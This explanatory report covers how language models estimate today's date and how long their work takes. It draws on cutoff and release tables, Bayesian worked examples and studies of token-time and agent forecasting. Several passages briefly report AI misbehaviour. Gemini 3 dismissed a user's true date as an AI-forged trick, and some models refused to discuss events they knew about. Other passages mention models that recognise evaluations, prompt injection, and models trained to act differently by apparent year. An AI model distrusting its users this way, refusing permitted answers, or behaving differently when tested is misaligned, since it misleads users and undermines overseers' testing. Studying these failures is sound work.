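A model may give outdated answers even when it has learned about a change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map. Most of the models that had learned about the reform still answered from the old map when the question gave no date, possibly because there is much more text about the old map. A model that tests its knowledge with such a question could therefore conclude that its training ended before the reform, so a question that names the event is a better check.

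A cutoff taught in post-training can also hide what a model knows about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing about anything later. When told its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The paper notes that GPT-4o might have guessed the date, because in October the press was already discussing a visit.

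Most of this evidence suggests that *E* is too early, so a positive correction is reasonable. A correction of three months would suit some models but is far too small for GPT-OSS.

### From the cutoff to the question

A model can't reach the public before its training data ends, and developers then need time for post-training and testing. The table gives this delay for eight models, to the nearest half month. Where a developer publishes only a month, the count starts at the end of it. The dates come from *LLMLagBench*, Li and colleagues, and Anthropic's own pages, including Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

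| Model | Published cutoff | Release | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | 4 March 2024 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 |
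| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 |

The median gap between training cutoff and release is a little over four months. Paleka and colleagues noticed in 2025 that this gap was shrinking. This trend makes it harder for a model to estimate its own delay, because its training text describes earlier models, which were usually released longer after their cutoffs.

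The other delay, from release to question, depends on how long people keep using the model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Opus 3 in January 2026, 22 months after its release, and Sonnet 4 in June 2026, after 13 months. It promises to keep its newest models in service for at least a year after release. Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, was still in service at the end of November 2026. Open-weight models have no such limit, since anyone who has downloaded one can run it for as long as they like.

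### A worked estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's knowledge seems to end in June 2025. The model places its actual cutoff three months later because its training data covers the last months before the cutoff thinly. Suppose also that its developer released it eight months after the cutoff and that people use it evenly over the next 16 months.

| Step | Months added | Date reached |
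|---|---|---|
| Knowledge seems to end | – | June 2025 |
| Correct for thin data | 3 | September 2025 |
| Release | 8 | May 2026 |
| Halfway through the period of use | 8 | January 2027 |

The central estimate is January 2027. For an 80% range, the model drops a tenth of the 16 months, or 1.6 months, from each end, which leaves about June 2026 to July 2027.

That range leaves out uncertainty in the correction and the release delay. If each had a standard deviation of two months, the range would grow by less than a month at each end, because most of the uncertainty comes from the long period of use. A consistent error in either number matters more because it shifts the whole estimate. The eight-month release delay is longer than any in the table above. With a four-month delay, the central estimate becomes September 2026 and the range runs from about February 2026 to March 2027.

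Assuming that use is spread evenly over time probably also makes the estimate too late. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, and many users switch to a new model when it comes out. If three-quarters of a model's use came in its first four months, the midpoint of its use would be less than three months after release instead of eight.

A model that treats the end of its knowledge as the present would answer "2025". In the example, that answer would be wrong for every public user because the model was released in May 2026, and it could be right only for the developer's staff testing the model before release. The current year is equally likely to be 2026 or 2027, or three times as likely to be 2026 as 2027 with the shorter release delay.

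Claude Sonnet 4 made this error in practice. It gave its cutoff as April 2024, and the coding agent that kept adding "2024" to web searches ran on it. Anthropic offered the model from May 2025 to June 2026, so "2024" was wrong throughout that period. Adding a three-month correction and a four-month release delay to April 2024 would have put its release in November 2024, six months too early. Adding half of a 16-month period of use would then have moved the central estimate of the current date to July 2025, when the model was in service.

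### A best guess or a refusal

A model could also say that it cannot know the date. This is literally true, and it avoids the risk that someone copies a guessed date into a contract or medical record. A model that can call a clock or search tool should do that instead of guessing.

A model without such a tool may still need to estimate the date to answer a question. Suppose a user asks the model in the example whether the 2026 men's football World Cup, which ended on 19 July 2026, is over. A model that assumes it is 2025 will describe the tournament as upcoming, and one that refuses to name a date will give no useful answer. On the example's numbers, there is about an 84% chance that the final has been played, so the model can say that the tournament is probably over and suggest checking the result.

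A model that misjudges its cutoff may also refuse to discuss events that it knows about, and Van Adrichem and colleagues list this excessive refusal among the harms of the error. Anthropic's help page gives each model's cutoff and warns that answers about later events may be inaccurate. The published cutoff helps with the first two terms of the estimate, but a user who wants to know today's date also needs the delays.

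A good reply to "What year is it?" from the model in the example would be "Probably late 2026 or early 2027, but I can't see a clock". If the user insists on a single year, the model should give the most likely one. Testers can check whether a range contained the true date and was narrow enough to be useful. The estimate's main weakness is that it depends on delays the model may have learned from an earlier generation of models, so any dated evidence in the conversation should take precedence.

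## Correcting the date from evidence in the conversation

A model that has guessed today's date from its training may then open a log file with an entry dated 3 March 2027. If software wrote the entry at the time and its clock was right, today can't be earlier than that date. Any reliably dated record sets an earliest possible date for today, and when a conversation contains several, the latest one sets the limit.

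The rule gives no upper limit, because someone could still read the entry in 2030. It also applies only to past events, such as a purchase on a receipt or the result of a match. A passport's expiry date may still be in the future, as may the dates in a conference programme or a novel set in 2040.

An unfamiliar product or office-holder is weaker evidence, because the model may not have learned the name in training. Even if the name is new, it mainly confirms that some time has passed since the training cutoff, which the model should have assumed anyway. Version numbers can add a little information. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), listed Fable 5.1 among the newest public models on 30 October 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A model that had learned only of Fable 5, from June, could infer from a mention of Fable 5.2 that months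 had probably passed, but it would have to guess how many from the pace of earlier releases.

### A worked update

In the earlier example, the model gives each of the 16 months from May 2026 to August 2027 a probability of 1/16. Suppose it then finds a file dated March 2027.

If the date is certainly right, only the six months from March to August 2027 remain possible. Each has a probability of 1/6, and the central estimate moves from January 2027 to the end of May.

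File dates are sometimes wrong, though. Suppose the model is 20 times as likely to meet this date if March 2027 has arrived as it is if March 2027 still lies ahead. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the evidence = odds before × 20 = (6/16 ÷ 10/16) × 20 = 12

or 12 to 1 that March 2027 has arrived.

| Period | Before the file | If the date is certainly right | If the date may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
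| May–December 2026 | 50% | 0% | 6% |
| January–February 2027 | 12.5% | 0% | 2% |
| March–August 2027 | 37.5% | 100% | 92% |

Even an imperfect date therefore raises the probability of 2027 from 50% to about 94%.

Where the file comes from also matters. If it is the newest file in a folder that someone works in every day, today is probably not long after it. Suppose the chance of finding no newer file halves with each month that passes. Then, if the date is right, there is a 76% chance that today is still in March or April. A contract from an archive wouldn't support this conclusion, because those are often years old.

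Taking the latest date in a large collection tends to pick out mistakes. If each of 200 files has a 1% chance of carrying a false future date, the chance that at least one does is 87%. It is safer to use the latest date that several independent records support.

The file could also carry a date outside the original range, such as 2029. The model shouldn't dismiss that date for being out of range, because the 16 months were only an assumption about how long people would use the model.

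### What can go wrong with each source

The table ranks five common sources of a date from most to least trustworthy. The order is a judgement about how each one can fail, not an experimental result.

| Source | What can go wrong | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Date that software adds to the system prompt | The user returns to the conversation days later, or someone typed the date by hand and never changed it | As today's date |
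| Search result | The article is old, or the search itself contained the wrong year | As an earliest possible present |
| User's remark | Typing error, joke, role-play or deception | As today's date, unless other evidence conflicts or a lot depends on it |
| Cached (stored) web page | The copy may be hours or months old | As an earliest possible present |
| Content of a document | Fiction, forecast, template or faulty clock | As an earliest possible present, if it records a past event |

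A search result ranks above a user's remark here because the user can't easily fake one. The reverse order could also be reasonable, since nearly everyone knows what year it is.

The system prompt is the first place to look for the date because the operator's software can copy it there from a real clock. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps include the current date at the start of every conversation. Those prompts do not apply to Claude's API, so developers who want the model to know the date should supply it.

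Developers who type the year by hand create a different problem, because the year goes out of date. Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises those using Gemini 3 Flash to add "Remember it is 2026 this year" to the system instructions. From 1 January 2027, that sentence will be wrong in any prompt that hasn't been updated. An earlier version of the advice gave the year as 2025. The same passage tells the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries. This guards against the tendency to add an old year to searches, which brings up old pages that seem to confirm the old date.

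Cached pages can mislead a model that searches for the time. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that the tool Claude uses to read web pages stores copies of them, so it may not return the latest version. The tool also doesn't support pages that generate their content with JavaScript, as many online clocks do.

A user in Portland, Oregon, described a likely example in a forum comment in May 2026. After the user repeatedly told Claude Opus 4.7 to look up the time on the web, it answered 9:25 p.m. when the time was about 9:30 a.m. It later attributed its answer to the time at which the tool had fetched or stored the page. This fits how the tool works, but it is only the model's own account, and an error so close to twelve hours could also come from confusing morning with evening. Comments in the same discussion suggested that Claude's phone app had a clock tool that gave the right time, and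 that the browser version had no such tool.

Each result from the fetching tool includes a timestamp for when the tool retrieved the content. The timestamp is good evidence that the current time is no earlier than that. If Opus 4.7's explanation is right, the model wrongly treated this earliest possible time as the current time.

### Dating text from its content

Many documents carry no date, so a model has to judge their age from their contents. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, included a test of this in a set of questions for language models in 2024. The model is given ten undated headlines from the front page of Hacker News, a technology news site, and has to name the exact day they appeared. One headline is about making a gram of the drug remdesivir, and another is about New Jersey needing programmers who know COBOL, an old programming language, for its unemployment claims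 system. Both suggest the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the correct answer is 5 April 2020.

The test is a limited measure of skill because it has one question and only the exact date counts as correct, so an answer of 6 April fails just as 2012 does. A model could infer that it was spring 2020, but it could probably get the day right only by remembering when those stories appeared.

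In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell events before their training cutoff from events after it. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could separate the two about 90% of the time. This ability can help a model estimate today's date, because recognising a headline as new is evidence that time has passed since its cutoff. It doesn't show how much time, because all events after the cutoff fall into one group.

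Older research dated texts by their wording and by the names and years they mentioned. *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026) describes a 2011 method by Kumar and colleagues that compared statistical models of the words in different texts. The method reduced the median error from 50 years to 23 on material that included books from Project Gutenberg. In a 2015 competition on dating newspaper text, one team also looked for years mentioned in the text and for names it could link to Wikipedia articles. An error of 23 years may be acceptable for a Victorian novel, but it is too large for choosing between 2026 and 2027. For recent text, a mention of a particular event or product is likely to help much more than wording.

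*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct a dating method that has a consistent error. The team trained a small language model to date passages by their wording, so that they could check whether AI-written imitations of prose from 1831 to 1930 matched their intended period. For each passage, the model gives a probability for each of 36 periods.

They compared the classifier's estimate for each imitation with its estimates for genuine passages of the same date and similar length. Suppose the classifier places genuine passages from 1870 at 1885 on average (invented numbers). An imitation of 1870 prose that it also places at 1885 is then typical of the period, although the raw result makes it look 15 years too modern. Matching for length matters because a short passage contains fewer clues.

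The same correction could help with new documents. A model's training data contains no text from after its cutoff, so the model will probably date new documents too early. Testers could measure the error on genuine documents with known dates and then adjust for it.

Some finance researchers want to prevent models from recognising documents. A model that recognises the company in an old transcript of a call with investors may use information from its training data about later events to "predict" them. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes two precautions. Some researchers replace names with labels such as "FIRM_1", while others also have a language model paraphrase the whole text. Those who paraphrase worry that details other than names can identify a document, but their worry doesn't show how well models can do this.

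### Rejecting good evidence

A model can also see the correct date and dismiss it as an error. In April 2025, a user of Google's Gemini 2.5 noticed that its reasoning described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to an error in the user's computer clock. When asked about this, the model apologised but then said that 3 April 2025 was about a year away. The forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025) quotes both replies.

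The best-known case is the exchange in which Gemini 3 rejected Andrej Karpathy's statement of the year. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025), Karpathy told the model that it was 17 November 2025 and gave it news articles, images and search results as proof. The model replied that he was trying to trick it and had made the evidence with AI, and it listed details in the images that it said showed they were fake. Karpathy then realised that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the same news, including a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and accepted the date.

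Karpathy's own post, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, supports this account, but he thought he might have been using an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt. If so, the source the model relied on most for the date was wrong, which gave it a second reason to reject what he told it. The published accounts rely on his post, and he didn't respond to a request for comment.

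An outdated prompt can't explain all such cases. The same article describes one involving Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI. Gemini 3's system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning, the model treated her newsletter as fiction and GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as made up. Its reply gave ordinary editing suggestions with no sign of these doubts.

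Search does not always correct a model's assumption about the date either. *Gemini's hypothetical present* is a user's account of asking Gemini 3 Pro, in February 2026, who led the US Department of War. The model found recent pages, including one with a US military web address, but its reasoning treated them as satire or an alternate reality. It still gave the right name, and the user complained mainly about the time and tokens it used on such theories.

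### Why a model may suspect a trick

Karpathy's evidence could fail to persuade the model. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the date is November 2025 and 1 in 100 that the user is faking the date. Because a trickster could produce articles and images that look as good as real ones, the evidence fits both explanations equally well, and the odds stay at 10 to 1 in favour of a trick however many articles Karpathy adds.

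Search results are different because they do not pass through the user. If the model is 100 times as likely to find matching news when the date is real, the odds become 10 to 1 that the date is real. These numbers are invented, but they fit what happened.

The error in this calculation is the starting probability of 1 in 1,000. Gemini 3's training data ran through 2024, so the year had to be 2025 or later by the time the public could use it. If the model had started with a probability of 20% for late 2025, the odds would have been 20 to 1 in favour of the real date as soon as Karpathy stated it.

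One plausible reason for such a low starting probability is that nearly every training text that treats a year after the cutoff as the present is fiction, a forecast or a mistake. A model may learn to treat all such text as invented, which works well during training but fails once people start using the model. The cases above don't test this explanation.

Another possible cause, suggested by Blair, is that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on evaluations that it came to expect them everywhere. When she gave it a casual coding task and asked how likely the task was to be an evaluation, its answers ranged from 10% to 65%. The problem extends beyond dates. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They’re Being Tested* that models are getting better at recognising evaluations.

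A commenter on the February post proposed a third cause, training against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Such attacks often try to make a model accept strange claims about its situation, so training against them could also make it doubt claims that are surprising but true.

Real news can also resemble a falsehood from the model's training data. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic stated in its prompt for Claude 4.6 that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without that sentence, the model would deny this, partly because its training data covered his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the sentence for Claude Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

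### When suspicion is reasonable

Some suspicion is justified because testers invent scenarios, some users lie, and AI can produce convincing images. Van Adrichem and colleagues also note that researchers have trained models whose behaviour changes with the apparent year. A false date can therefore matter for safety.

A stated date that conflicts with a model's training data is more suspect than one that is only later than the data. For example, a model trained on data about events in 2024 has good reason to reject a claim that it is 2022, but not a claim that it is November 2025. Disagreement between two sources is a stronger reason for doubt than a late date, as is a user who would gain from a false date, for instance by making an expired permit look valid. In those cases the model should check a clock or run a search. If it can't, it can state which date its answer assumes.

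Developers can reduce a model's unnecessary suspicion, but the wording of their instructions matters. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by stating that crabs never existed. True news from after the training cutoff can look like such a contradiction to the model. The guide suggests declaring the supplied text the only source of truth for the session. This should make the model accept recent news, but it would also make it accept a forged document.

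A narrower approach is to describe particular events. In its prompt for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic describes a June 2026 suspension of access to two of its models and instructs Claude not to deny that it happened. Anthropic explains that the suspension came after Claude's training data ended, and tells Claude to look for newer information where it can. Such a notice works only for events the company expects users to ask about.

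Anthropic's November 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 includes a more general instruction. The prompt gives the model the current date and its cutoff, the end of January 2026, and tells it to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would if they were talking to someone from the current date. The model should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check. A model that follows the instruction will accept that it is November 2026 but won't confirm the results of that month's elections until it can look them up.

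## Judging duration from the amount of text produced

A model can't work out from today's date how long its last reply took to write. If the conversation has no timestamps, the model has to estimate the time mainly from the length of the reply.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, built a hypothesis on this clue. Their *token-time hypothesis* proposes that models treat tokens as small units of time and infer how much real time has passed from the length and order of the text. As an equation,

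elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

### When the equation works

A 2,000-token reply takes 25 seconds at 80 tokens a second and 100 seconds at 20 tokens a second. A model that assumed the wrong one of these speeds would misjudge the duration by a factor of four, even if it counted the tokens exactly. As long as the speed didn't change, that factor would be the same for every reply and so easy to correct.

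The equation fails for the user's side of the conversation, where the time per token has no typical value. The user figures in the table are invented.

| Event | Tokens | Time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a reply at 80 tokens a second | 2,000 | 25 seconds | 0.0125 |
| Model writes the same reply at 20 tokens a second | 2,000 | 100 seconds | 0.05 |
| User thinks while typing a question | 20 | 2 minutes | 6 |
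| User pastes in a long document | 3,000 | 5 seconds | 0.0017 |
| User returns the next morning and types "Thanks" | 1 | 10 hours | 36,000 |

The model's two speeds differ by a factor of four, while the user's differ by a factor of more than 20 million, so Wang and colleagues apply the equation mainly to the model's own output. The equation also fails for tool calls.

Researchers can also make elapsed time proportional to token count by design. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), which tests models on problems that keep changing while they think, includes a "Token Clock" that advances the simulated world by a fixed amount for each token. If a model generates *n* tokens before acting and the clock runs at *κ* tokens per simulated second, its action arrives *n*/*κ* simulated seconds late. With *κ* set to 80, 2,000 tokens always take 25 simulated seconds, even if the server took a minute to produce them.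 Doing well under this clock shows that a model can keep its reasoning short, but not that it can judge real seconds. The benchmark has a separate setting for that, which uses the actual time the model took.

### Which of two replies took longer

To test their hypothesis, Wang and colleagues took 300 pairs of replies from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both replies in each pair answered the same prompt, but one was much longer. They asked six open models to judge which reply had taken longer to generate. Two were small, two were large, and two had extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

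The researchers repeated the test in six settings with different clues. In two of them, they altered the timestamps so that the longer reply appeared to have taken less time, and counted the answer that matched the timestamps as correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Text only | Hint that time is proportional to tokens | Token counts | Timestamps that fit the lengths | Timestamps that conflict | Conflicting timestamps and token counts |
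|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 83.0 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.8 | 71.2 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.8 | 84.5 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B (reasoning) | 87.9 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 91.5 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

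All six models did better than chance at picking which reply took longer from the text alone. When timestamps and text length conflicted, the two reasoning models nearly always followed the timestamps, but the other four often chose the longer text. Adding correct token counts made those four worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.3%, meaning it chose the longer reply about 84% of the time, even though that reply had taken less time according to the log.

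Wang and colleagues also had a model sort the explanations that came with the answers. When timestamps and token counts conflicted, Llama 3.3 70B cited the timestamps in 93% of its explanations, but only 43% of those answers were correct. It may have subtracted the times incorrectly, or chosen the longer text and cited the timestamps anyway.

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can perceive the passage of time by connecting tokens with wall-clock time. The experiment supports a weaker claim. In all three settings without timestamps, including the one with text only, the prompt told the models to assume that one model had written both replies at the same constant speed. If that speed is *v* seconds per token, it cancels out:

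time for A ÷ time for B = (tokens in A × *v*) ÷ (tokens in B × *v*) = tokens in A ÷ tokens in B

A model could therefore score 100% without being able to estimate how many seconds a token takes. It only had to identify the longer text, or compare two numbers when token counts were given. The models were judging finished replies by other models, so the test doesn't show whether a model can judge elapsed time while writing its own reply.

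In the text-only setting, models tend to assume that longer text took longer to generate, even without a hint that length and time are proportional. But between 26% and 44% of each model's explanations appealed to the content of the replies, such as how difficult the topic was. For five of the six models, answers explained by content were less accurate than those based on length.

Two further experiments tested whether the models' behavior showed a sense of time. In one, Wang and colleagues asked 2,017 questions with and without a sentence such as "Time is running out!" Adding the sentence shortened replies by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on hard science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets. The researchers acknowledge that "quick" and "brief" have similar meanings, so a model could have learned to give hurried users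 shorter replies without connecting the amount of text to time.

The other experiment, BombRush, was a game in which a model had to find a bomb on a grid within 300 simulated seconds. Each token of reasoning used up a fixed amount of that time. In two of the four models tested, the reasoning became shorter as the countdown ran but stayed at a steady length in a version with no time limit, which suggests that the countdown caused the change. But on average, all four models wrote more per move with the bomb than without it. Three models' reasoning mentioned that shorter text would save time in between 2% and 28% of cases, while the fourth's never did. The game displayed the remaining seconds before each move, so the models could respond to the countdown without having to track time themselves.

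### How well models know the length of their own text

The token count in the equation can also be wrong. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 1,000 summaries with target lengths of 100 to 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. The models estimated the length of short summaries well but made larger errors on longer ones.

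Software can keep count for the model. When Xiao and colleagues inserted a running total at the end of sentences, Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of government reports missed their target length by an average of 34 tokens, down from 109. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, didn't improve on that test until it was also given a worked example.

To forecast how long a reply will take, a model has to predict the reply's length before writing it. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, found that models' internal activity contains some information about this length. They trained a *probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict the reply's length at the end of the prompt. On school mathematics problems, its predictions for Llama 3.1 8B were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. At 80 tokens a second, an error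 of 42 tokens is about half a second. The length is partly predictable from the prompt alone, since a formula that used only the prompt's length and wording achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median guess.

However, a model may not be able to report what a probe can read. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) asked models to predict the length of their answers in tokens. Base models' predictions had almost no correlation with the true lengths, even with worked examples. Fine-tuned models did slightly better but were still much less accurate than probes. These studies mostly used small models, so large assistants may predict their own output lengths better.

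### Estimates in seconds

Garikaparthi asked models to estimate the duration of their own work in seconds, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The four experiments covered forecasts, comparisons between tasks, estimates after a task, and agentic work. According to the paper's summary, forecasts were four to seven times too long, but this applies only to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The two small models' median forecasts were too short.

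The larger models' forecasts correlated with the true times, at 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o. The small models' forecasts showed no significant correlation.

Garikaparthi then varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. Its median forecast was 7.8 times the true duration at the lowest setting and 3.8 times at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the drop to the work taking longer with more reasoning, which brought its duration closer to the human-scale forecasts, rather than to better forecasting.

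A similar test on Qwen3-8B is harder to interpret. With its optional thinking mode on, the model wrote three to five times as many tokens, and its median forecast fell from 0.78 to 0.59 times the true duration. Garikaparthi concludes that the model didn't account for its own reasoning, but it probably allowed for some of the extra time. If its forecasts had stayed the same while the work took three to five times as long, the ratio should have fallen to about 0.16 to 0.26, so the forecasts must have grown too. They also followed the true durations more closely in thinking mode, with a correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.03.

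Telling a model how far off its forecast was might make its later forecasts more accurate. GPT-5's forecasts averaged 13.2 times the true duration on five tasks. After Garikaparthi told it how far off one forecast had been, its forecasts on five other tasks averaged 2.3 times the true duration, though individual forecasts were still wrong by a factor of two to four. Because the tasks differed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

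Comparisons between tasks suggest that the models judged time by difficulty rather than by the length of the answer. GPT-5 did worst on pairs in which the task labelled as harder finished sooner. In most of these pairs, the harder task had a short, structured answer and the easier one invited open-ended writing. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, supposedly a trivial task, took 20.3 seconds. A model that could predict the length of its answers should have got many of these pairs right.

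The models did no better when Garikaparthi asked again after they had completed both tasks. This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models could usually pick the longer-running reply. However, many of Garikaparthi's pairs took almost the same time, while Wang and colleagues chose replies of very different lengths. Their prompt also mentioned a constant speed, which may have drawn the models' attention to length.

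When Garikaparthi asked how long a single finished reply had taken, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. If GPT-4o based its estimate on the length of the text, the estimate implies a writing speed about a fifth of its real one. GPT-4o may not have used the length at all, and the follow-up prompt seems to have quoted only the start of each reply, which would have hidden its length.

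The agentic experiment had six tasks in which the models could run commands and edit files. Garikaparthi published each estimate as a multiple of the true duration. The table converts these multiples back into approximate times.

| Task | GPT-5: forecast | GPT-5: actual | GPT-5: estimate afterwards | GPT-4o: forecast | GPT-4o: actual | GPT-4o: estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a landing page | 6 min | 53 s | 11 min | 1.5 min | 8 s | 10 s |
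| Debug a project | 7 min | 44 s | 5 min | 3 min | 12 s | 30 s |
| Analyse data | 4 min | 41 s | 3 min | 4 min | 616 s | 30 s |
| Build a command-line tool | 10 min | 75 s | 30 s | 8 min | 615 s | 30 s |
| Refactor old code | 8 min | 67 s | 31 min | 5 min | 609 s | 6 s |
| Write a test suite | 25 min | 57 s | 5 min | 20 min | 611 s | 12 s |

Both models forecast about 4 minutes for the data analysis, but GPT-5 took 41 seconds and GPT-4o took more than 10 minutes. Both forecast the longest time for the test suite. The forecasts seem to depend on the task description and hardly at all on which model does the task.

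GPT-4o's forecasts for its four long runs were within a factor of 2.5, closer than the 5 to 10 times error in Garikaparthi's summary. These runs are doubtful evidence of accuracy, though, because a ten-minute limit probably stopped them. All four ended between 609 and 616 seconds, and GPT-4o completed only two of the six tasks. If the limit did stop them, nobody knows how long the tasks would have taken. GPT-4o's estimates after the runs were much worse, at 30 seconds or less for runs of over 10 minutes. If it spent most of that time waiting, the amount of text it produced would have given it little sign of the delay.

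### Forecasts by current agents

Garikaparthi's tasks were short, and the models tested are now old. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) presents a larger test of 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, grouped here by the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Benchmarks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam questions | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | 52 |
| Web, office and other computer use | AppWorld, AssistantBench, OSWorld 2.0, TUA-Bench, PPTArena, WildClawBench | 84 |
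| Programming | Terminal-Bench 4.0, ProgramBench, DeepSWE, ALE-Bench, METR public tasks | 54 |
| Reproducing or doing research | CORE-Bench, PaperBench, PostTrainBench | 17 |
| Professional and business tasks | Agents' Last Exam, YC-Bench | 15 |

The main experiments ran Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. Besides forecasts, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents could estimate how long a finished run had taken and whether they could work for a requested time.

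Each agent was asked to forecast how many minutes a task would take. In a separate session, the agent then did the task with no time limit while a timer ran outside its working environment. Keeping the sessions separate prevented an agent from adjusting its work to match its forecast. Fable 5.1 gave no number for six of the tasks.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Bias | Typical deviation | Slope |
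|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 |

Most forecasts were too long, as were those of the larger models in Garikaparthi's study. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. The slopes were close to 1, and Astra's 95% confidence interval (0.97 to 1.29) includes 1.

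Much of Sol's extra error comes from its bias. If its errors are roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, dividing every forecast by three would reduce its typical deviation from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable's. The remaining error varies from task to task, so no single correction would remove it. For a task that takes 10 minutes, a forecast that misses by a factor of 2.6 is about 4 minutes or 26 minutes.

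### An hour and a half for nearly everything

Earlier agents had done much worse at adjusting their forecasts to the task. Before building the full test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to rewrite the program from scratch. Each agent had to give its forecast in minutes on the first line of its output.

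Both agents tended to forecast around an hour and a half regardless of the program. Their slopes were only 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, so when a program took ten times as long, their forecasts were less than twice as long.

Opus 4.8's forecasts were more accurate than GPT-5.5's, mostly because its runs lasted longer. The two models made similar guesses, but Opus 4.8's runs averaged 85 minutes, close to its usual guess, while GPT-5.5's averaged only 17.5 minutes. Opus 4.8 came within a factor of 1.5 of the true time in 64% of its forecasts, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. On Opus 4.8's runs of less than 25 minutes, its forecasts were about as wrong as GPT-5.5's.

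More information about a task didn't reliably help either. In a follow-up, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Opus 5 and Sol the task description alone, then added the documentation, and then let them explore the program with tools before making a forecast. Neither agent became consistently more accurate, and Sol's forecasts, which were already too long, became longer.

Slopes were near 1 in the main experiment, but this may not mean that agents have learned to forecast since these studies, because the tasks changed as well as the models. ProgramBench contains one kind of work, while the full suite ranges from exam questions to research projects. An agent that knew only that exam questions take about 2 minutes and programs about 90, and always gave those two answers, would have a slope close to 1 across both kinds of task and 0 within each kind. Current agents might be doing something similar.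 Measuring the slope separately within each benchmark would show whether they can also tell a long program from a short one.

### Whose time the forecast describes

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether the forecasts were times for humans repeated from training text. They asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional", in 4,100 new sessions with a single text-only question each.

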